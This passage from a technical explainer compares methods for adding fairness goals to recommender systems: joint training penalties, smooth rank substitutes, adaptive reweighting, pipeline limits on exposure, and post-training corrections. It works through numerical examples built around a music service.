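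Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't provably achieve pairwise fairness. For example, suppose the margins are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 when users click an item from one group, and 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 when they click one from the other. Both sets average 0.05, so the correlation is zero. But the model ranks the clicked item higher in three of four pairs for the first group and in only one of four for the second.

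### Getting positions into the loss

The Google penalty uses scores, but exposure depends on positions, so joint methods that target exposure have the same problem as Li and Hong's adapter. In the five-song example, where A's songs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and B's score 0.5 and 0.4, raising B's better song to 0.55 leaves it in fourth place. The gradient of exposure is therefore zero and does not push the song's score up, even though a large enough increase would improve its position.

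The adapter relies on partial swaps during training, and several joint methods have their own smooth substitutes for sorting. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, use the fact that an item's rank is 1 plus the number of items that score higher. They replace each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. In its basic form,

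smooth rank of item i = 1 + Σ 1/(1 + exp((s_i − s_j)/τ)), summed over all other items j

where s is the score and the temperature τ sets how gradual the curve is. With τ = 0.1, B's better song has a smooth rank of 4.08 at a score of 0.5 and 3.89 at 0.55. Its actual rank is 4 in both cases, but training can now tell which way to move. With τ = 0.01 the smooth rank is closer to the real one, but the same increase in score changes it by less than 0.0001. An engineer has to choose between a substitute that is accurate and one that gives a useful gradient.

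Singh and Joachims make the ranking random instead. Their model draws the first item with a probability proportional to exp(score), draws the second from the remaining items in the same way, and continues until the list is full. This is known as the Plackett–Luce model. Any single ranking still has fixed positions, but its probability changes smoothly with the scores. The gradient of the expected value to users is then

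average over sampled rankings of (value − average value) · gradient of log(probability of the ranking)

At each training step, the method samples some rankings, calculates how useful each one is, and makes the better ones more likely. A similar calculation gives the gradient for unfairness. Neither measure has to be smooth, so the method can optimise NDCG directly.

The disparity measure also fixes a problem with their 2018 linear programme, which could require a proportional split of exposure that no ranking could achieve. The new measure applies a penalty only when the group with higher merit gets more exposure, relative to its merit, than the other group. The group with lower merit may get more than its proportional share, which is often unavoidable because every position must be filled.

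In this approach, the spread of the scores matters as well as their order. In the five-song example, one of B's songs comes first 32% of the time, but multiplying all five scores by ten lowers that to 1.6%. Training can therefore reduce unfairness just by making the scores more alike, which makes the rankings more random and so spreads exposure. In Singh and Joachims's simulations, rankings became more random as λ increased.

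DELTR makes the most drastic simplification, since it counts only the probability of taking first place. That probability is a smooth function of the scores and quick to compute. The penalty is

γ · max(0, exposure of the others − exposure of the protected group)²

where γ plays the role of λ and each exposure is an average per person. The penalty is zero whenever the protected group has at least as much average exposure as the others. Increasing γ therefore cannot by itself push the protected group past equality, whereas a quota that an operator has set too high can.

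### Reweighting the training examples

Other methods change how much each recorded interaction counts and leave positions out of the loss. Copying each play of a lesser-known artist, as in pre-processing, gives it a fixed weight of 2. Newer methods adjust the weights while the model trains. *Promoting Two-sided Fairness with Adaptive Weights for Providers and Customers in Recommendation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents Ada2Fair, which does this in two stages. First, a weight generator produces a weight for each interaction, taking into account fairness to both providers and customers. The recommender then trains on the weighted interactions.

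FairDual, from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, derives its weights from a floor for the worst-off group of items. The model should minimise its total loss on the condition that no group's own loss exceeds a limit. Xu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising

Σ s_g · (loss on the interactions of group g), summed over all groups

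with s_g = 1 − μ_g. The number μ_g is a shadow price, the economists' term for what a constraint costs at the margin. After each batch, FairDual estimates from the model's current top recommendations how much each group is getting, and it raises s_g for groups that fall short.

The prices are updated this way because of a flaw in how most joint methods train. Computers can't process millions of users in one step, so training works on small batches. This works for an ordinary loss, because the loss over all users is the sum of the batch losses, but a fairness penalty can't be added up this way. Suppose artist A gets 30 places and artist B gets 10 in one batch, and the next batch has the reverse. The artists are equal over both batches, but a penalty calculated on each batch separately is based on a gap of 20 both times, so the model is trained to correct an imbalance that doesn't exist.

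Xu and colleagues call the resulting error the Jensen gap. They prove that it grows as batches get smaller and the number of groups increases, and they confirm both effects in a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items. FairDual carries its dual variables from one batch to the next, and its error is provably bounded if users arrive in random order. Penalties based on the Gini index, which defines fairness differently, have a similar problem.

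### When the goals conflict

All the methods with a fixed λ use one weight throughout training. Wu and colleagues object that finding good weights takes many trial runs, and that the best weight changes as training proceeds. Their method, Multi-FR, recalculates the weights at every step. It can include several fairness terms at once, such as gaps in list quality between men and women or between age groups, and gaps in exposure between genres.

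Suppose a model has only two parameters. Let g₁ = (2, 0) be the direction that improves recommendations for listeners fastest, and g₂ = (−1, 1) the direction that improves exposure for lesser-known artists fastest. The gain in each goal from a small step is roughly proportional to the dot product of the step and that goal's direction. The dot product of g₁ and g₂ is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2. Because this is negative, the goals conflict, and a small step in the best direction for listeners reduces the artists' exposure.

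With a weight of λ, the step goes in the direction g₁ + λ · g₂. The table shows the gains for steps of equal length.

| λ | Direction | Gain for listeners | Gain for artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.90 | −0.63 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 |

With λ = 1, the objective gives the artists' goal the same weight as the listeners', but the step brings the artists no first-order gain. With λ = 0.5, the step harms them. Only a λ between 1 and 2 helps both groups, and that range will change at the next step because the gradients will change.

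Multi-FR uses multiple-gradient descent, which looks for the mix α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₂ with the smallest length. For two goals there is a formula, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1:

α = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖² = 4/10 = 0.4

The mix is 0.4 · g₁ + 0.6 · g₂ = (0.2, 0.6), and its dot product with both g₁ and g₂ is 0.4, so both goals improve equally. This is the same direction as λ = 1.5 in the table, so the algorithm in effect sets λ to 1.5 for this step, then recalculates it at the next. When the shortest mix has length zero, no small step can improve both goals, and training stops.

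Such a stopping point is called Pareto stationary. This is a weaker condition than the Pareto optimality that Wu and colleagues say their method guarantees. Every point on the accuracy-fairness frontier is Pareto stationary, but other points that are worse on both goals may be too. Even if training reaches the frontier, the operator doesn't choose which point on it. Wu and colleagues run the training five times and keep the run whose worst loss is lowest.

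The result also depends on the units of each loss. If an engineer expressed the artists' loss in units ten times smaller, g₂ would become (−10, 10) and the shortest mix would be about (0.82, 0.98). Measured in the original units, listeners would then gain ten times as much as artists. Multi-FR includes an optional step that normalises the gradients, but how to normalise them is itself a decision about how much each goal counts. Automatic weights spare the engineer a search for λ, but the engineer still makes the judgement that λ expressed through the choice of units and normalisation, where fewer people will look for it.

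### What the model can learn

The main argument for joint training is that it changes the embeddings and other parameters that produce the scores. Suppose the base model has seen so few plays of two newcomers' songs that their embeddings are identical. It then gives both songs the same score for every listener, and an adapter that takes only those embeddings as input must give them the same correction. A re-ranker could only show both songs to more people. If joint training gives the few recorded plays more weight, it can separate the embeddings and learn which listeners like which song.

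A simulation by Singh and Joachims demonstrates a related advantage. It has 100 queries with ten candidates each, on average eight from a majority group and two from a minority. Each candidate's true relevance is the sum of two features, x₁ and x₂, capped at 5, but for minority candidates the model receives a zero in place of x₂. A minority candidate with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2 therefore has a true relevance of 4, but the model receives the same features as it would for a candidate with a relevance of 2.

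The researchers trained a model of the form θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. With a small λ, it used the two features about equally. As λ increased, it relied more on x₁, the feature that was reliable for everyone. They also trained an ordinary model without a fairness term and re-ranked its output with their linear programme. These re-ranked lists became less fair as λ increased, because the estimates of merit were too low for the minority and a larger λ enforced fairness more strictly according to those estimates.

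This is good evidence against re-rankers that use the base model's scores without correcting them, but weaker evidence against re-ranking in general. LinkedIn's correction, for example, compares scores with actual responses within each group. Joint training also had an advantage in the simulation because the training data included the true relevance of minority candidates, which real systems often lack. If users had rarely seen or clicked on those candidates, joint training would have relied on bad information too.

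The DELTR paper also tests what happens when the training labels are unfair. In this experiment, the model had to find experts on a topic among people who posted to a mailing list. The training lists put male experts first, followed by female experts, male non-experts and female non-experts. An ordinary model that knew each person's gender ranked all the women at the bottom, including the experts. DELTR with a large γ gave women more exposure and also found more of the real experts. But FA\*IR re-ranking with a high target was also among the best methods, and hiding gender from the model gave the most accurate results. The bias was unusually easy to remove because it had been added by gender alone.

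Joint training can also help when group labels are scarce. At Google, Beutel and colleagues had group labels for only a small percentage of items, so they could not use methods that need the labels when the service builds the list. A joint objective needs labels only for the training pairs. The model can apply what it has learned to unlabelled items with similar features.

Zehlike and colleagues add a legal argument for joint training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had discriminated by race when it threw out the results of a firefighters' test on which white candidates had done better than black ones. The court did allow employers to consider racial impact while designing a test. Zehlike and colleagues compare re-ranking people after scoring them to throwing out the results, and joint training to designing the test. The argument concerns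 people competing for jobs and has little bearing on songs or news articles.

### Where joint training breaks down

Engineers have to choose λ before they know its effect. To draw a curve of accuracy against fairness, Singh and Joachims have to train a separate model for each value of λ. A value that works on one dataset may fail on another, and it can produce a different balance when the company retrains on new data, because both gradients will have changed. Multiple-gradient descent avoids the search for λ but gives engineers less control over the result.

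Any change to the goal also requires retraining the whole model, even a change as small as moving a genre from one group to another.

The training objective may also differ from the operator's goal. DELTR's objective does not directly count exposure in second place, although that position also gets a lot of it. FairDual protects the accuracy of the model's predictions of a group's plays, not the number of places the group gets. A model could predict perfectly who likes a newcomer's song and still rank it eleventh for all of them, which would leave it out of a ten-song list. An engineer can detect such failures by measuring exposure in the final lists, but training will not correct them because the loss is already low.

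Finally, it is hard to tell what the added term did. Unlike a re-ranker, a jointly trained model has no earlier list to compare with, so the engineer has to train a second model without the term, and two training runs can differ for other reasons. At Google the data and the models changed constantly, and Beutel and colleagues reported results for one model picked at random from several test models. They could show that the gap between the groups had narrowed, but to find out how, they had to compare how often each model ranked one group's items above the other's with how often users clicked on each group's items. This comparison explained the overall pattern, but not why any particular item had moved.

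## Limits set by earlier stages of the recommendation pipeline

Re-rankers and jointly trained ranking models can score or reorder only the items that earlier stages pass to them, and those stages discard nearly the whole catalogue. A music service that wants more exposure for lesser-known artists can therefore fail even with a well-designed re-ranker or training objective, if those stages drop the artists' songs.

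### From millions of items to ten slots

Retrieval removes more items than any other stage. It usually runs several candidate generators in parallel, as *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes. One generator might look up words in a search index, while another finds items whose embeddings are close to the user's. The second kind uses an approximate search that examines only part of the catalogue so that it can finish in milliseconds.

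If the pooled candidates are still too many for the main model, a smaller model that needs less compute scores them first and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Engineers call this light ranking, pre-ranking or coarse ranking. The full ranking model then makes several predictions about each remaining item, a formula combines each item's predictions into one score, and the re-ranker arranges the final list.

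A stakeholder goal can go into any of these stages, with different limits:

| Stage | What a goal placed here can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Which items have any chance of appearing | Where later stages rank those items |
| Light ranking | Which retrieved items the full model examines | What retrieval missed |
| Full ranking | The predictions for each candidate | What earlier stages dropped, and how the formula combines the predictions |
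| Score combination | How much each prediction counts, and any bonus for a group | Errors in the predictions, and the mix of items in the list as a whole |
| Re-ranking | The order and mix of the final list | Which candidates it receives |

Small disadvantages at each stage compound. Suppose retrieval returns 2,000 songs, 200 of them by lesser-known artists. The light ranker keeps 400 songs, and the full ranker passes 50 of those to the re-ranker. If songs by lesser-known artists are half as likely as other songs to be kept at each ranking stage, about 21 remain after the first and about one after the second. Their share of the candidates falls from 10% to less than 3%.

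### A ceiling on exposure

Suppose the one surviving song is by artist B and the page has ten slots. The usual position weights for ten slots add up to 4.54, and the top slot has a weight of 1. B can therefore get at most 22% of the exposure, even if the re-ranker always puts the song first. In tenth place, B would get 6.4%. Two songs would raise the ceiling to 36% and three to 47%, so a target of 40% requires at least three of B's songs in the candidate set, no matter how large the bonus or how strict the quota.

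A provider's maximum exposure across all users can be much lower. If B's one song reaches the re-ranker for only one listener in ten, B can get at most 2.2% of total exposure. The same limit applies to FairRec. It could guarantee each business in its Google test 261 places because it could put any business on any user's list, but a business that is a candidate for only 100 users can appear on at most 100 lists.

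An operator can pass longer lists to the re-ranker. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes the results fairer but takes more computation. Longer lists help only if the missing songs were just below the cut, so they can't recover a song that the approximate search never examined. The early stages also use models that need less computation but are less accurate, so they may drop B's best song for this listener and keep the third-best, which the re-ranker would then promote.

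### When the same items reach everyone

Other items have an advantage because they are candidates for far too many users. *Random Isn't Always Fair*, by Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter (2022), shows how this can make a fairness measure backfire.

In one example, ten users each get four candidates from a pool of ten producers, A to J, and look only at the top item. When the service ranks by relevance, every producer gets exactly one view. But J is in all ten candidate sets, usually in last place, while each of the others is in three or four. If the service shuffles every list at random, J has a one-in-four chance of being seen by each user and can expect 2.5 views, while six other producers drop to 0.75 each. The Gini index of exposure rises from 0 to 0.22, even though shuffling gives the candidates within each list equal exposure.

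According to Bower and colleagues, this can happen in practice when a service pads short candidate sets with popular items, which are available to every user but may not be very relevant to any of them.

Their solution is another re-ranking method. It draws each list at random, as in the Plackett–Luce model, but gives each item a weight of

α · exp(β · r) + 1/(W + α)

where r is the relevance score and W is the number of candidate sets that contain the item. If β is equal to α, a large α makes the ranking follow relevance, and an α close to zero favours items that are rarely candidates. In the ten-producer example, weights of 1/W alone would give J 1.01 expected views and the other producers between 0.91 and 1.12.

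Bower and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 2,000 users and 1,000 items, in which each user had 40 candidates and viewed ten. Ten low-relevance items appeared in far more candidate sets than the rest. Under random ordering, the most-viewed 1% of items received more than 20% of all views. The ordinary Plackett–Luce method reduced this share to 6% at best, and the new method to 2%.

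A second test used records of loan applicants and included the joint training method from Singh and Joachims's *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*. None of the existing methods, including that one, reduced the top 1%'s share below 12%. The new method reduced it to below 3% at the same quality of recommendations. Joint training had made exposure fairer within each list, but it had no information about how often each person was a candidate.

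The researchers built the imbalance into both tests, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but not how common it is. They report seeing randomisation increase inequality in practice but give no figures from Twitter.

Group quotas avoid this problem. If every list gives a group 30% of the exposure, the group gets 30% of the total. But quotas require enough candidates from the group, and neither quotas nor the weighting method can add candidates. A producer who appears in one candidate set can get at most one view from it. Bower and colleagues accept that severe imbalance may require changing the candidate sets. They prefer to leave retrieval alone because its sources run independently, and coordinating them could slow the service or leave some users with too few candidates.

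### Guaranteeing enough candidates

Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, change the candidate sets. They call a set "irrecoverably unfair" if it contains too few relevant items from a group for any later stage to produce a fair list. Many re-ranking methods also define fairness in proportion to the candidates they receive, so they preserve any unfair split in those candidates.

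Reserving a fixed number of places for each group is simple but doesn't guarantee that the items will be relevant. Twenty songs by newcomers might include five that the listener would enjoy, or none if the retrieval model predicts poorly for newcomers. Wang and Joachims therefore set a target for the number of *relevant* items from each group. Retrieval takes the group's t highest-scoring items, where t is the smallest number that meets the target.

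The method uses past clicks to estimate how many of those items are relevant. Like LinkedIn's score correction, it gives more weight to clicks on items that users were less likely to see, up to a cap that keeps a few rare clicks from dominating the estimate. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty and requires the lower figure to meet the target. This ensures, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that the group has enough relevant candidates on average, even if the retrieval model is biased against it.

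When the model is less accurate for a group, or there is less data on it, t usually has to be larger, and the service spends more because it processes more candidates at the next stage. Wang and Joachims point out that this gives the operator a financial reason to collect better data on neglected groups.

The experiments used 30,000 queries from a Microsoft search dataset with simulated clicks, and pages with no recorded clicks were the disadvantaged group. Only the two versions of the method consistently found enough relevant items from both groups. Weighted clicks without the safety margin worked most of the time, but failed more often for the disadvantaged group, where the estimates were noisier.

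The guarantee has two weaknesses for a music service. It applies to the average over all requests, so a particular listener's candidate set may still contain no suitable songs by newcomers. It also assumes that users had some chance of seeing every item under consideration, so a service that has never shown the newcomers' songs would have to show some before it could estimate anything.

### Diversification across stages at Pinterest

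Retrieving more candidates from a group doesn't help that group if the ranking model puts them all at the bottom. Pinterest therefore adjusts both retrieval and ranking to show a wider range of skin tones in beauty and fashion images, as Silva and colleagues describe.

Pinterest's main measure is the share of requests for which every skin-tone range appears in the top k results. If retrieval returns all the ranges for only 60% of requests, re-ranking cannot raise this share above 60%. For retrieval, Pinterest first modified its keyword search and later added methods for searching by embedding. One fetches more images than it needs and then selects among them. Another divides the images into buckets and searches each bucket separately.

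At the ranking stage, Pinterest moved from simple greedy re-rankers to a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of items that are useful and different from one another. Silva and colleagues advise against simply boosting the scores of under-represented content, partly because engineers tend to tune such boosts only when they introduce them. A separate component decides which requests need diversification, since skin tone is relevant to a make-up search but not to a furniture search.

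In live tests of the ranking methods, diversity rose and engagement stayed level or improved. Silva and colleagues infer that the earlier system may not have been on the frontier between diversity and usefulness. They add that diversifying retrieval can move the frontier because it gives the ranker better options. LinkedIn similarly ran its re-ranker after both of its ranking stages.

However, Pinterest's measure is easy to satisfy because one image anywhere in the top ten counts as representation, even in tenth place with 6.4% of the exposure. Neither stage can compensate for a shortage of suitable images in the collection, which Pinterest could address only by finding more.

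### Fair components and unfair systems

Each model in a pipeline can meet a fairness goal while the combined system misses it. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a service ranks four books by multiplying the predictions of two models, one for the probability of a click and one for the rating after a click.

| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
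|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating prediction | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either prediction alone puts a non-white author first, the two white authors in the middle and the other non-white author last. Ranking by the product puts both white authors on top, because their books score moderately well on both predictions, while the non-white authors' books score high on one and low on the other. With logarithmic position weights, non-white authors would get 56% of the exposure under either prediction alone but 36% under the product.

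Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, fairness in the individual predictions can carry over to a ranking by their product. Ranking by the product gives the same order as ranking by the sum of the predictions' logarithms. If the logarithms and their sums have symmetric distributions within each group, two groups with the same median on each prediction also have the same median on the product. Half of each group then ranks in the top half of the list.

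In a simulation with independent predictions, matching the two groups' score distributions on both predictions cut the exposure gap from 0.53 to 0.04. When the predictions were negatively correlated in one group, the same correction cut the gap only from 0.54 to 0.25. On that second dataset, a lighter correction that matched only the average and spread of the scores left a larger gap when applied to both predictions (0.39) than when applied to either one alone (0.23 and 0.15).

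Wang and colleagues found more encouraging results in a large production recommender that combined a click prediction with two predictions of user satisfaction. They measured the gap in pairwise accuracy between two groups of items. The gap was between 0.067 and 0.088 when they added a fairness penalty to the training of just one model, depending on the model, and 0.013 when they added it to all three, each trained separately. Most of the predictions in this system were correlated with one another, which made the favourable conditions more likely to hold.

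Joint training of a single stage has this problem because the fairness term acts on one model's output, while the user sees the combined result of several models and a formula, often built by different teams. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) cites the problem as one reason to correct a system after training. A re-ranker at the end of the pipeline avoids it by working with the combined score. Wang and colleagues agree, but note that services often lack the group labels a re-ranker would need.

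### When fair systems compete for a slot

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves a more general result for systems that compete for the same space. The paper uses individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given purpose have similar probabilities of each outcome.

Suppose two people are equally suited to a job, and a recruiter bids with probability 0.5 to show each of them an advert. A grocery service bids with probability 0.8 for the first person, who buys a lot of groceries, and 0.2 for the second, who buys few. Both advertisers are fair by their own standards. But if the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advert with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

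Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for essentially any two tasks and any rule for deciding between them when they compete, some individually fair systems produce an unfair result together. The theorem doesn't imply that every combination is unfair. They also show that components that look unfair in isolation can form a fair system. An audit that tests each component separately can therefore pass an unfair system or fail a fair one.

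A simple fix is to choose the task at random first and then run only that task's system. If both tasks are equally likely to be chosen, both people in the example would see the job advert with a probability of 0.25. However, more slots would stay empty, because the grocery service could no longer use a slot that the recruiter declines. The first person would see an advert 65% of the time instead of 90%.

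A feed in which songs, podcasts and adverts compete for places has the same structure. Even if a music team trains its model to treat newcomers fairly, podcasts may still displace the newcomers' songs mainly for the listeners who would have liked those songs most.

### Models that merge the stages

A single model might avoid these problems if separate stages cause them. X's Phoenix component still retrieves items before it ranks them, so it can rank only the items it has retrieved. Outsiders can see from X's published code where a rule acts, but they would also need the trained parameters and live data to find out how many of a provider's posts are retrieved.

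*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one model that generates recommendations directly. It reports a 1.6% increase in watch time on the main app of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the system handled only a quarter of all requests on Kuaishou and its lighter version. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts its running cost at 10.6% of the multi-stage system's, which gives other companies a strong reason to copy it. *OneMall* (2026) presents a family of such models for Kuaishou's shopping business.

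These systems offer a new place to add a stakeholder goal. *GR-LLMs* (2025) explains that, after initial training, OneRec improves its rankings using a reward model, which scores the quality of recommendations. The recommender learns to make higher-scoring outputs more likely than lower-scoring ones. A service could add the exposure of lesser-known artists to that reward. Because OneRec generates whole lists, the reward could use the songs' actual positions, without the smooth substitutes for sorting that other joint methods need. It would also apply to the final output rather than to one of several predictions.

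This is still joint training, so changing the goal requires retraining the model. A reward calculated on one list at a time also leaves out the exposure an artist gets from other users' lists, which caused the problem in Bower and colleagues' example.

A merged model still filters out items early. Generative recommenders commonly represent each item as a short code and generate it piece by piece, keeping only the most probable partial codes at each step. If the model assigns a low probability to the first piece of the code for a newcomer's song, it drops the song before completing the code. This has the same effect as a missed candidate, but it is harder to spot because there is no candidate list to inspect.

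An operator could raise the probability of certain codes during generation without changing the model's parameters. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) belongs to this line of work. Similar items often share the beginning of their codes, so a bonus on an early piece would also help songs the service did not mean to promote. The operator could instead have the model generate 50 songs and re-rank them into a list of ten. If only one of the 50 is by B, the ceiling is again 22%.

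## When a correction after training can equal joint training

Even when the candidate set contains every suitable song, a re-ranker starts from the scores of a model trained for another goal. Whether this is a disadvantage is partly a mathematical question, and most of the answers come from research on fair classification. A classifier makes a yes-or-no decision about each case, such as whether to grant a loan. The mathematics is easier than for ranking because a classifier doesn't have to order the cases or fit them into a limited number of slots.

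The nearest equivalent at a music service is deciding whether to notify a listener about a new song. The service can err by sending a notification the listener doesn't want or by not sending one for a song the listener would have played. Suppose it also wants to treat songs by newcomers as fairly as those by famous artists. It can include that goal in the objective when it trains a classifier, or train the classifier for accuracy alone and then correct its output.

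### Group thresholds on an exact score

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two fairness requirements. Equal opportunity requires that, among songs the listener would play, newcomers' songs lead to notifications as often as famous artists' songs. Equalised odds also requires equal notification rates for the two groups among songs the listener would skip.

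Their correction leaves the trained model as it is and gives each group its own threshold. Suppose famous artists' songs have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, newcomers' songs have scores of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15, and the service has to decide whether to send a notification 100 times at each score in each group. If the scores are the true probabilities of a play, a single threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest mistakes. Notifications then reach 83% of the listeners who would play the famous artists' songs but only 60% of those who would play the newcomers' songs. The way to achieve equal opportunity with the fewest mistakes is to also send notifications for 78% of the newcomers' songs that score 0.45, chosen at random. This adds 35 plays and 43 unwanted notifications.

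Lowering one group's threshold by 0.05 has the same effect as adding 0.05 to all its scores, so setting a separate threshold for a group is equivalent to giving it a fixed bonus.

In their main theorem, Hardt and colleagues prove that a correction based only on the score and the group can do as well as any fair rule based on all the data. The theorem assumes that the outcome is yes or no, that each score is the true probability of a yes given everything the service knows about the case, and that the service knows the group when it decides. The result holds however false positives and false negatives are weighted, and for any fairness requirement that depends only on how decisions, outcomes and groups occur together.

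The proof works because two cases from the same group with the same true probability are interchangeable. Suppose 60% of the newcomers' songs that score 0.45 are jazz, and a jointly trained classifier sends notifications for only the jazz songs in that set. Sending notifications for a random 60% of the set gives the same expected numbers of plays and mistakes, because the score already accounts for whatever the genre reveals about the listener's response. Some of these corrections therefore have to choose at random.

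Real scores are never exact, so Hardt and colleagues also bound how much their errors can matter. For each combination of group and outcome, they compare the share of cases above a threshold under the real scores with the share under the exact ones. Let d be the largest gap at any threshold. If every mistake counts as 1, the best correction has an error rate at most 2√2 · d higher than that of the best fair rule. With d = 0.02, the difference is at most 5.7 percentage points. It may be much smaller, but an operator who doesn't know the exact scores can't calculate d.

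Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, reach a similar result for courts that decide which defendants to detain before trial. They assume that the court knows each defendant's true risk of committing a violent crime and can tell the defendant's group from the data, and that the risks are spread continuously between 0 and 1. The rule should maximise

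crimes prevented − c · people detained

where c is the cost of one detention in units of crimes prevented. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c. If the groups must have equal detention rates, or equal detention rates among people who would not have offended, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group.

The reason is simplest when the court must detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group. The same logic applies when a recommender fills a group's quota with that group's highest-scoring items.

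The theorem also implies that some of the loss from a fairness requirement comes from the requirement itself, whichever method is used to meet it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this loss for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with 30% of them detained. Equal detention rates for black and white defendants would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, compared with the rule that considered only safety. If the risk estimates were exact, joint training could not have lowered that figure, because the group thresholds are already the best rule that meets the requirement.

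*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) considers the requirement that the selected people succeed at the same rate in every group. Under this requirement, the best rule sometimes selects the lowest-scoring people in one group instead of the most promising. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that for courts, this can mean releasing the defendants with the highest risk of reoffending. Similarly, a recommender that had to achieve equal click rates for two groups of songs could have an incentive to recommend the songs in one group that are least likely to be clicked. A correction after training can still implement such a rule, but an ordinary bonus or quota cannot, since both favour the highest-scoring items within each group.

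### When the correction lacks information

All these results require the correction to work with accurate scores. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) give an example of how badly a correction can do when it starts from the classifier's yes-or-no decisions instead.

The same example works with songs. Suppose a listener would play half of all songs. Whether the artist is famous predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time, and whether the genre matches the listener's taste does so 90% of the time. Among songs with the same outcome, fame and genre match are unrelated.

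| Artist | Genre matches | Share of songs | True probability of a play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Yes | 43% | 99.4% |
| Famous | No | 7% | 67.9% |
| Newcomer | Yes | 7% | 32.1% |
| Newcomer | No | 43% | 0.6% |

The most accurate classifier sends a notification for every song by a famous artist and for none by a newcomer. It ignores the genre and is wrong 5% of the time. The service then corrects these decisions to achieve equalised odds. Each decision shows only which group the artist belongs to, so the correction cannot distinguish one newcomer's song from another. To achieve equalised odds, it has to send notifications for the same share of songs in each group, and the resulting decisions are wrong half the time.

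Joint training would instead choose the classifier that predicts from genre, which satisfies equalised odds exactly and is wrong 10% of the time. The correction makes five times as many mistakes.

If the service had kept the probabilities in the last column, the correction would have done as well as joint training. With a threshold of 0.8 for famous artists and 0.2 for newcomers, it would have selected exactly the songs whose genre matches. An engineer can avoid this version of the problem by saving the probabilities instead of the final decisions.

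In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the correction falls short of joint training even though it receives scores, because the model can use only one feature. Training for accuracy selects fame, so all newcomers' songs have the same score and no threshold can separate them. With the numbers above, the corrected predictions have a mean squared error of 0.25, the same as a constant guess. Joint training would select genre instead and give an error of 0.09.

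The second example is more relevant to recommenders, where each song's embedding has a limited length. If a model uses most of its capacity to predict plays of popular songs, the details that would distinguish newcomers' songs may not affect the scores.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to take fairness into account in the general case, but they don't recommend joint training alone. Finding the best fair classifier exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a classifier that looks fair on its training data may not be fair on new data. Their method trains with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining unfairness.

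Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, compare the two methods more generally. They assume that the recorded outcomes are unbiased and that today's decisions don't affect future data. Both methods have the same objective, joint training can use every feature, and the correction starts from yes-or-no decisions. For each method, Tang and Zhang consider all the pairs of rates that it can reach while satisfying equalised odds:

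- the true positive rate, or the share of wanted notifications that the service sends;
- the false positive rate, or the share of unwanted notifications that it sends.

They prove that the set of pairs the correction can reach lies inside the set that joint training can reach. Correcting decisions is equivalent to joint training with the extra rule that cases from the same group with the same initial decision must have the same chance of a yes. An extra rule can never improve the best result, though it may leave it unchanged. In the song example, the correction can reach only pairs in which the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, as with a coin toss. Joint training can also reach a true positive rate of 90% with a false positive rate of 10%.

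Tang and Zhang explain that the theorem doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues, because an exact score contains more information than a decision. The theorem compares the best results each method could reach with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that joint training will do better in practice. When Tang and Zhang tested several published methods on real data, the correction by Hardt and colleagues came closest to satisfying equalised odds, though it did not have the lowest error.

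### A correction with the same objective

A correction can also use the original features. Ţifrea and colleagues designed FRAPPÉ to convert joint training methods into corrections of this kind. Like Li and Hong's adapter, FRAPPÉ leaves the base model unchanged and adds the output of a second, usually much simpler model, T, to its scores. Training looks for the T that minimises

distance from the base model's outputs + λ · unfairness

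The unfairness term can be the penalty from any joint method. Because T works from the features, the service doesn't need to know a case's group when it decides, whereas it would with group thresholds. The distance term compares the corrected outputs only with the base model's, so it doesn't need a record of what users chose.

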